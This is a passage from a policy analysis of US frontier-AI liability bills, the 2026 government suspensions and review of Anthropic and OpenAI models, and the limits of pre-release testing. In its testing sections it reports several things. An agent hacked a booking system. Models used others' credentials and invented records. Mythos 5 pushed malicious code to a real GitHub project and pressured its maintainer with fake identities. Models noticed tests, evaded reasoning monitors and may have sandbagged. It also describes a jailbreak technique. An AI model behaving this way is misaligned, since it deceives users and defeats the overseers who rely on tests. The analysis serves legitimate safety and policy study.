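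His autumn 2026 proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is narrower than a general right to sue. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, users would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either.

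The wording addresses Ohm's concern, raised at the September 30 hearing, that hacking laws often require proof of intent and that Congress wrote them with human hackers in mind. Ohm wanted lawmakers to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if the developer was careful. Krishnan described Hawley as seeking "strict developer liability" too, but Hawley's bill sets a lower standard. If a company spent $100 million on safeguards that most experts thought adequate, and its agent still crashed a bank, the company would pay under strict liability but probably not under Hawley's bill.

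Courts would also have to divide the blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user didn't ask for a hack, the company that built the agent may have rented the model from another company, and the booking system was evidently easy to break into. A slow lawsuit is tolerable over a gym class, but after an attack on a hospital network, the defendants would have good reason to spend years blaming one another.

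The most serious objection is the one behind Shavell's case for regulation, that a court cannot collect money a company doesn't have. A narrow threshold makes this problem worse because it exempts small developers from review, and they are also the least able to pay damages. A small company selling a distilled copy of a frontier model might therefore have little to fear from either review or lawsuits.

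Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, thinks it is a mistake to choose between liability and regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he agreed with Hawley that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objected to people who support liability mainly as a reason to reject regulation. His example was an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale that Sacks had shared online. The businessman Mark Cuban pointed out in reply to Sacks that AI liability would itself require new laws or decisions about how to apply existing ones.

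### Why Hawley wants both

Hawley does not treat liability as a substitute for testing. In 2025 he introduced S. 2938, his testing bill with Blumenthal, one day before he introduced the AI LEAD Act with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over AI systems as they can over defective toys, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). In September 2026 he asked for a vote on S. 2938 two weeks before announcing his bill on agents. At the September 30 hearing he argued for liability while Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938.

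S. 2938 fits Hawley's low opinion of administrators because it would give officials information but no power to refuse a release, unlike the kind of licensing agency he was wary of in 2023. It also fits his distrust of the companies. When AI executives called for regulation in September, Hawley complained that they were also backing an antitrust exemption, permission to work together and a role in writing the rules. "No, no, no," he said, according to MeriTalk. He declined to say whether AI threatened humanity, but he thought companies should not be able to call their products out of control and escape responsibility for them.

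The two bills could reinforce each other, because an unfavorable report from the Energy Department would help prove that a developer had reason to know what its agent could do. This would give the developer a strong financial reason to add safeguards before release.

The main weakness is secrecy, because many of the department's tests would be classified. A hospital suing over an attack could struggle to obtain the report or use it in open court. The sponsors could fix this by requiring an unclassified summary of each finding that a judge and jury could read and understand.

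## How Washington held back models in 2026

Although the Trump administration rejects mandatory licensing, in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch. Those two episodes are the closest the country has come to testing government permission before release.

### The June order

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their strongest models. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

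The 30 days cover only the time before a developer shares a model with "trusted partners," the vetted organizations that get it ahead of the public. The order does not limit how long the model may then stay restricted to those partners. A company could not enforce the 30 days, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is also narrow. In the Federal Register text, it applies only to the order's section on frontier models and doesn't limit officials' other powers. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days after Trump signed the order, seven weeks before the voluntary framework was due.

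### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block most hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of security partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US directive to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. A company that had verified citizenship could have kept serving Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable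 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider such controls.

The legal basis was export control, which normally keeps sensitive technology from foreign rivals. The letter gave no details of the danger. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws.

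The source was a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tried the same thing on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight that could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 took very little capability away from foreign hackers.

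Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government's letter contained nothing to check Anthropic's results against. But Anthropic reports that government testers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Before launch, Anthropic had worked with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Three days after launch, the government changed its position because of one outside report. The episode supports giving officials some power to withdraw a model, since no check before release will find every flaw. But it is a poor example of how to use that power, because the flaw seems to have been minor and the remedy removed the model from every customer.

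On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests.

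Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, send them its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for government research. The company describes this as partly a continuation of earlier work. But those officials controlled whether its best product could go back on sale, and it is impossible to know how much Anthropic would have offered otherwise.

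On June 18, while the models were off, Democratic Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked him to explain the department's legal authority, technical evaluations, criteria for restoring access and "evidentiary thresholds" by June 26, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Liccardo's office. A month later, Obernolte's FRONTIER Act and Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act proposed emergency powers like the one the government had improvised, but with conditions written into law.

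### The GPT-5.6 preview

On June 25, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model only to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials cited security concerns and wanted time for testing. They issued no order, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary.

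OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it instead offered the model to about 20 companies and shared their names with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer." In an X post quoted by teiss, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea," but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

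The public evidence of danger was thin here as well. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version fell below the company's "critical" level for hacking ability. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a short-term step but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

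CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light." OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

A White House official rejected the term, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies." But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. Altman also described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes. If those changes removed real dangers, they would be the best evidence that the delay did some good, but outsiders cannot tell without a public list of them.

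### A private framework

Officials had until August 1 to finish the voluntary framework. On August 3, the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not publish the framework. The order classifies the test for covered models but not the framework. An official told Axios that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

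Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several offices would take part, with no single agency in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant, but the company could have been using it internally for months by then.

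The framework excludes open models, so this trial will produce no evidence about the releases that are hardest to undo. It may still cover most of the models that worried the administration, because the leading American companies usually keep their best models closed.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Smaller developers could not read the final version, and Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Even the invited companies were working from memory a month later, because the White House had not let them scan or photograph the document. One person told Axios (*Scoop*, September 9, 2026) that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean." A voluntary process whose terms only the largest companies can read carries the same risk of regulatory capture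 as a licensing law.

On the day the White House declared the framework complete, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) sent six senior officials a letter with nine requests. In the letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns but argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They asked what standards officials used to restrict a model, which agencies made the decision, and how a company could submit evidence or appeal. They also asked how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and what law let officials demand changes to a model while threatening export controls.

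The senators asked for an answer within 30 days. In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported that more than two dozen organizations on the left and right called in early September for the framework to be published. It was still private on October 13, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner asked, among other things, whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

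### The autumn releases

GPT-6 Astra was the first important model to arrive after the framework. It was also the first that OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability, meaning it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This made it an obvious candidate for the government to hold back.

Washington did not visibly hold back OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety testing, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). In *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He said the process was voluntary, but added, "But we of course did it." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had requested no changes, according to *OpenAI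 rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). The model went to a limited group of organizations on September 3, with a version for paying ChatGPT users planned for the following days. It is unclear how much of the delay, if any, the government caused.

Anthropic's next big release went even more quietly. On November 9, the company made Claude Fable 5.2 available to all users and opened Mythos 5.2 to organizations that applied, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK's AI Security Institute and two private organizations, METR and Frontier Design, as outside testers. So at least one foreign government agency still had early access, which partly answers Conner's question.

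The US government may still have been reviewing models. Anthropic had promised in June to submit its most advanced models, and a confidential framework allowed reviews to take place without the public knowing. But neither autumn launch involved a public request to wait or an export order. The two delays that can be dated, 19 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6, both fell between June 12 and July 9.

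### Voluntary or not

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without a law, through a series of steps. In his view, the government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, and its use of export controls against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other company. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after the export control directive.

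Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to restricting models in secret. Under the present arrangement, he writes, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could also delay one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own. He does not claim that either has happened. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

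The administration replies that companies take part by choice and may release models when they like, but its officials have not always described the process that way. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

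GPT-5.6 is a clear case of de facto licensing. OpenAI wanted an open launch, gave it up at the government's request and waited for approval that no law required. Fable 5 is different because Anthropic was obeying a formal order about a model already on sale. Astra is a weaker example of de facto licensing than GPT-5.6 because OpenAI would probably have waited anyway.

The government does not seem to have treated similar models consistently. On June 22, ten days into Anthropic's suspension, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose abilities rivaled those of Mythos, and met far less political resistance. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) concluded that it was no longer clear what had triggered the concern about Anthropic. OpenAI built its model for security specialists, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the government suspended Mythos 5 even though it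 also went only to vetted security partners. A real licensing agency would have had to treat the two models alike or explain why it didn't.

"Licensing" describes what happened to GPT-5.6 well, but whether it describes the autumn is unproven. The most useful evidence would be a leading developer declining a review, releasing a comparable model and facing no consequences. Few companies are likely to try this so soon after Anthropic's suspension. Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace this uncertainty with a formal approval requirement.

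### How written rules would have changed the summer

The pending bills would have treated the two models quite differently from the way the administration did, and not always more gently.

| Rule | Fable 5, after Amazon's report | GPT-5.6, before its launch |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Off for 19 days | About 20 customers for 13 days |
| American AI Security Act | No recall power | Review of 30 days, plus up to 30 more |
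| FRONTIER Act, July version | Suspension of up to 45 days at first, but only over an imminent catastrophic risk | No wait |
| Anthropic's draft | Suspension only if a federal judge agreed | No wait |

A written deadline would not have shortened either delay. OpenAI's 13-day delay was less than half the basic review period in the American AI Security Act, and Anthropic's 19-day delay was well within the FRONTIER Act's 45 days. But a company can plan around a deadline. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a maximum period after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, notes that nobody had defined when the review of GPT-5.6 started or what would happen if it ran over. The deadline would also have to cover the time a model spends with trusted partners, because officials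 held GPT-5.6 at that stage.

Thirteen days is not a reliable forecast for future reviews, either. CAISI was working on one family of models from a company that could afford to station engineers in Washington. Reviews would take longer if five companies submitted models in the same month, and a start-up might have no engineers to spare.

A published threshold would probably have made the biggest difference to Anthropic. It is hard to see how a jailbreak would count as an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage if older models could produce the same results. For less extreme cases, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things: how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little skill it needs, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique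 would score close to zero on the first. De Mooy points out that export rules already set public technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government keeps its assessment methods secret. Officials could publish limits for AI without revealing their classified tests.

Written reasons for the suspension would have mattered less to Anthropic than to its competitors and customers, who had no way to learn what standard the company had failed. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique by the evening of June 12, but the suspension still lasted until July. De Mooy wants the government to state the result of each review, its grounds and how a company could get a restriction lifted, with only narrow omissions for national security. But in June, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

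These two cases can't show whether a review would catch a dangerous model, because nobody has shown that either model was dangerous. Both also come from one administration, which had been fighting Anthropic over a defense contract since February. A different president might have ignored Amazon's report or handled it with a phone call, and a less cooperative company might have sued. An appeal would have been the most direct protection against a hasty decision. If the law had required a judge to review the directive within a week, Amazon's report and Anthropic's rebuttal would have been in court by June 19, 11 days before the government lifted the controls.

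## Whether examiners can judge a model before release

A license and a blocking power both depend on examiners who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one model in 500 is dangerous, and that examiners catch half of the dangerous models and wrongly flag one safe model in 50. For every 500 models, they would flag about ten safe ones and have an even chance of flagging the dangerous one. About 19 in 20 flagged models would therefore be safe, and a model that passed would still have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous.

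Even this mediocre test would be worth having if the potential harm were large enough, because it would halve the risk. But officials could not fairly refuse a license because of one bad result, and the public could not assume that an approved model was safe.

### What examiners can measure

Examiners are best at measuring what a model can do. To test hacking, they put the model in a practice network with known flaws and count how many it exploits without help. They can't ask a model to build a real virus, so biologists use written questions and "uplift" trials, which compare how far people get on a laboratory task with and without the model's help. In a reply reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says Anthropic has seen "concerning results" in such trials. The company's filters now block so much harmless biology that competitors advertise looser ones.

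Testers measure jailbreak resistance by attacking a model's safeguards and recording which attacks succeed. METR, a nonprofit, measures autonomy by giving models tasks that take skilled people a known amount of time and finding the longest ones the models can usually finish.

A model that passes one of these tests has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may have it too, since the testers may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools. Tests of resistance to attack have a similar problem, because testers can miss weaknesses. Testers spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around them within days of the model's launch.

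Government examiners find weaknesses that companies miss. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that the published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and none found by CAISI. That may understate CAISI's work, because the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments. A letter released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, urged the White House to allow publication where possible.

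It is harder to measure how a model will behave than what it can do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three methods: fixed tests for known kinds of misconduct, monitoring of real use, and "auditor" agents that keep changing a task to provoke bad behavior. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Before release, though, monitoring covers only use by the developer's own staff, and OpenAI warns that researchers may use models differently from customers.

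### Rare failures, new tools and later changes

If a model did something dangerous once in a million tasks, testers who ran 10,000 tasks would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. They would need to run about three million tasks for a 95 percent chance, which would cost about $60 million at $20 of computing for each long task. If customers then gave the model 100 million tasks a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day.

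Auditor agents improve the odds of finding a failure by searching for the conditions that cause it instead of sampling at random. They can show that a failure is possible, but not how often customers will run into it.

Even a developer with complete records can miss serious cases. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. An outside examiner with 30 days and no right to those records would have been very unlikely to find the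 January case.

AISI made a similar discovery in July, about a month after Mythos 5 went to its first customers. It asked the model to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its early attempts failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed the episode from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 attacked again in 83 percent of replays, while three other models attacked in 0 to 13 percent.

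These results suggest that the behavior was common once the model got into that situation. Examiners who never put it there would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it uses for general release, so the test is better evidence of the model's tendencies than of what an ordinary customer would have encountered.

An examination's results can also become outdated if the developer later retrains the model, connects it to a company's payment system or lets it direct other models. De Mooy calls the last of these a "structural blind spot" because dangerous abilities can come from several models working together. Examiners could require a new test after each major change, but someone would have to decide which changes were major.

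### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that this recognition might make the company's alignment tests, which check whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended, less sensitive than they looked.

Newer models are probably harder to judge. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being tested than it had found in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card (the safety document published with a model) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Its scores fell slightly on one set of biology tests and rose slightly on a harder set, and Mowshowitz wondered whether it was deliberately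 doing badly. The scores alone can't rule that out, so OpenAI was sensible to apply its strongest biology safeguards anyway.

The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. In a study OpenAI describes, models that thought a lot about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

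Tests may rank models more reliably than they measure how safe each one is. This is a problem for licensing, which usually needs an absolute standard. An agency could avoid part of the problem by asking whether a new model is riskier than those already on sale. But two models with the same score may not be equally dangerous if one is much more capable.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best public evidence of how well outsiders can check a developer's claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its July models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the company's internal version of the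 report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of the company's alignment training and safeguards. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

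A licensing official could have approved the July models on this evidence. But reassurance based on a model's limited ability weakens as models become more capable. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 2 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is 1 in 1,000. If a successor has a 40 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 1 in 50.

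METR had much better access for its second review. It used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published the review on November 5, four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

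Eleven weeks is longer than the 60-day maximum in the American AI Security Act, but METR was studying how fast a whole company was progressing. Examining one model could be quicker.

### Why drug approval works

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked whether the agency's method would transfer to frontier models. They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments on a product and bases the license at least partly on them. They concluded that a simple copy of the drug system would fit frontier AI badly, and identified four areas of mismatch.

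One difficulty is defining the product. A pill contains the same chemical in every pharmacy, but an agency licensing a model would have to decide whether the license covered the weights, the weights and their safety filters, or the whole online service. Anthropic answered the government's objection to Fable 5 by training a new filter, so a license for the weights alone would not have covered the filter that had failed.

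Carpenter and Ezell also point to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody knows the probabilities of the possible harms. FDA reviewers have decades of records on how drugs damage the liver or the heart. No comparable record exists for AI models that could correct the 1-in-500 chance of danger assumed in these examples.

The harm from a model may also spread. This weakness seems the most important, because drug trials miss rare failures too. A trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that strikes fewer than one in 1,000. The FDA approved the diabetes drug troglitazone in 1997, and its maker withdrew it in 2000 after doctors linked it to dozens of deaths from liver failure. Such a mistake is terrible, but the harm mostly reaches people who take the drug and stops when they stop taking it. A computer worm or an engineered virus can hurt people who never used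 the model and keep spreading after the developer withdraws the model.

Finally, one drug company normally runs the trials, makes the pills and writes the label, while several firms work on an AI system. One trains the model, another retrains it, and a third connects it to a hospital's records. An agency that licenses only the first firm has not examined the system the hospital uses.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval later. They expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules, and they think better testing could overcome some of the difficulties. *Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador's more favorable study, also recommends that agencies and companies improve their tests before approval begins. S. 2938 would fit this sequence, since it would require testing now and leave licensing to a later Congress.

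Supporters can reply that a legal requirement sometimes has to come before good tests exist. Congress required evidence of drug safety in 1938, when trials were crude, and rigorous trials became routine only after the 1962 law. Without a requirement, an AI developer has little reason to invent a test that could delay its own product. But medical researchers had worked out the randomized trial by the late 1940s, so Congress could require an existing method in 1962, and nobody has found a method as general for testing AI.

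### Approving an argument instead of a test score

Approval could depend on a developer's overall argument for safety rather than on one test. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that an installation is acceptably safe. The regulator looks for gaps in the argument. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model has no tendency to try.

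Anthropic already publishes arguments about the risks its models pose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. They published their argument with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, including sudden changes as models get larger.

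Under this approach, an official can reject a particular step. METR did much the same in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research (METR, 2026). METR then prepared an updated review in response to planned changes. A licensing agency could have kept the model off the market until Anthropic made those changes.

Releasing a model in stages can supply more evidence for the case. Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not offer them generally until June, about two months after selected partners got access. An agency could approve the preview based on laboratory tests and then, before general release, require a revised case that includes the partners' findings.

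The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer chooses the evidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI regulator would need enough skilled staff to run its own tests and challenge the developer's account. Otherwise, a safety case could be less useful than a crude test that the developer did not write.

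### Staff, money and a queue

CAISI has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan, according to Transformer. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that contains CAISI, has asked to raise CAISI's base budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that CAISI could use more but told lawmakers that people with the right skills can earn much more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

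CAISI has also struggled to keep senior people. In April, the White House removed its new leader, Collin Burns, after four days. Paul Christiano, who became its head of safety in 2024, is now only an adviser (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

The Energy Department's laboratories and the NSA have the cleared staff and classified computers that CAISI lacks. But those staff have other jobs, and the NSA does not publish its staff numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many could test models. New recruits often wait months for a top-secret clearance. Computing is less of an obstacle if the law makes developers pay for it, as drug companies pay for their own trials. Even METR relies on developers for free access to their models.

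The number of reviews could grow quickly. Epoch AI's projection implies more than 50 new models a year trained with over 10^26 operations from 2027 through 2029. Models also arrive in bunches. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, around the time that GPT-6.1 Terra and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 came out, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #192*.

Suppose developers submit 50 models a year at irregular intervals, and one team of six specialists reviews each model. Six is the number of METR staff to whom Anthropic gave near-employee access in October, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Each specialist costs $400,000 a year with overheads, and teams work 50 weeks a year.

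| Length of each review | Teams needed just to keep pace | Teams needed for an average wait of ten days or less before a review starts | Specialists in those teams | Yearly cost, without computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 4 | 5 | 30 | $12 million |
| 8 weeks | 8 | 10 | 60 | $24 million |
| 11 weeks | 11 | 13 | 78 | $31 million |

CAISI also studies foreign models and has other duties, so it might afford four teams today. If each review took eight weeks, those teams would finish 25 models in the first year and leave 25 waiting. Under approval like the MONITOR Act's, a model submitted at the end of that year would wait about another year for its review to begin. Under deemed approval, many models would go on sale with little or no examination.

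Sorting the models first by how much review they need would help a lot. If ten of the 50 got an 11-week review and the other 40 a one-week check, three teams could do the work and a fourth would provide some slack. Choosing the ten would be hard. GPT-6.2 Astra sounds like a minor update to GPT-6 Astra, but it was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI itself.

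The government could instead station examiners at companies rather than assign them to releases. METR tried a version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Six government examiners at each of five leading developers would total 30 people, however many models the companies released. They could follow a model through training and read internal records that an examiner visiting for 30 days never sees. They might also grow too friendly with the company, which is why the NRC limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one nuclear plant.

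## Effects on investment

An approval law could affect companies' investment in frontier AI in four ways. Each review would add a fixed cost for staff, testing and lawyers, whatever the model earns. Waiting for a decision would delay revenue. Officials might refuse a model after the company has paid to train it. But approval might persuade wary customers to buy, which would make investment more attractive.

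At the earlier illustrative figure of $5 million per review, the fixed cost would hardly matter to the largest developers, such as Google and OpenAI. They would worry more about delay and the risk of refusal. By comparison, *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which FDA approval for a high-risk medical device cost $75 million on average.

### What a 30-day wait costs

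Suppose a new model earns $20 million a day for 180 days, or $3.6 billion, before a better one replaces it. If a review delays the launch by 30 days and the replacement still arrives on its original date, the model is on sale for only 150 days and the company loses $600 million, a sixth of the total.

A delayed model's replacement will still come out on schedule if it comes from a developer that doesn't have to wait, such as a Chinese company publishing weights or an American one just under the compute threshold. If every developer has to wait 30 days for every model, all releases move back equally, so the delayed model still sells for 180 days. Its revenue arrives a month late, which costs investors who expect a 15 percent annual return about $44 million.

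The larger loss also shrinks if customers keep paying for the company's previous model in the meantime. If that model brings in $14 million a day, the company loses only the $6 million difference.

| What happens during a 30-day wait | Loss on a $3.6 billion model | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement keeps its date, and the older model earns nothing | $600 million | 17 percent |
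| The replacement keeps its date, and the older model earns $14 million a day | $180 million | 5 percent |
| Every developer's releases move back 30 days | $44 million | 1.2 percent |

The company would have a loss like this with each new model. The size of the loss can depend more on whether competitors also have to wait than on how long the wait is. A 60-day review that applied to everyone would cost the company about $89 million per model, half as much as a 30-day review that applied to it alone while its older model kept selling.

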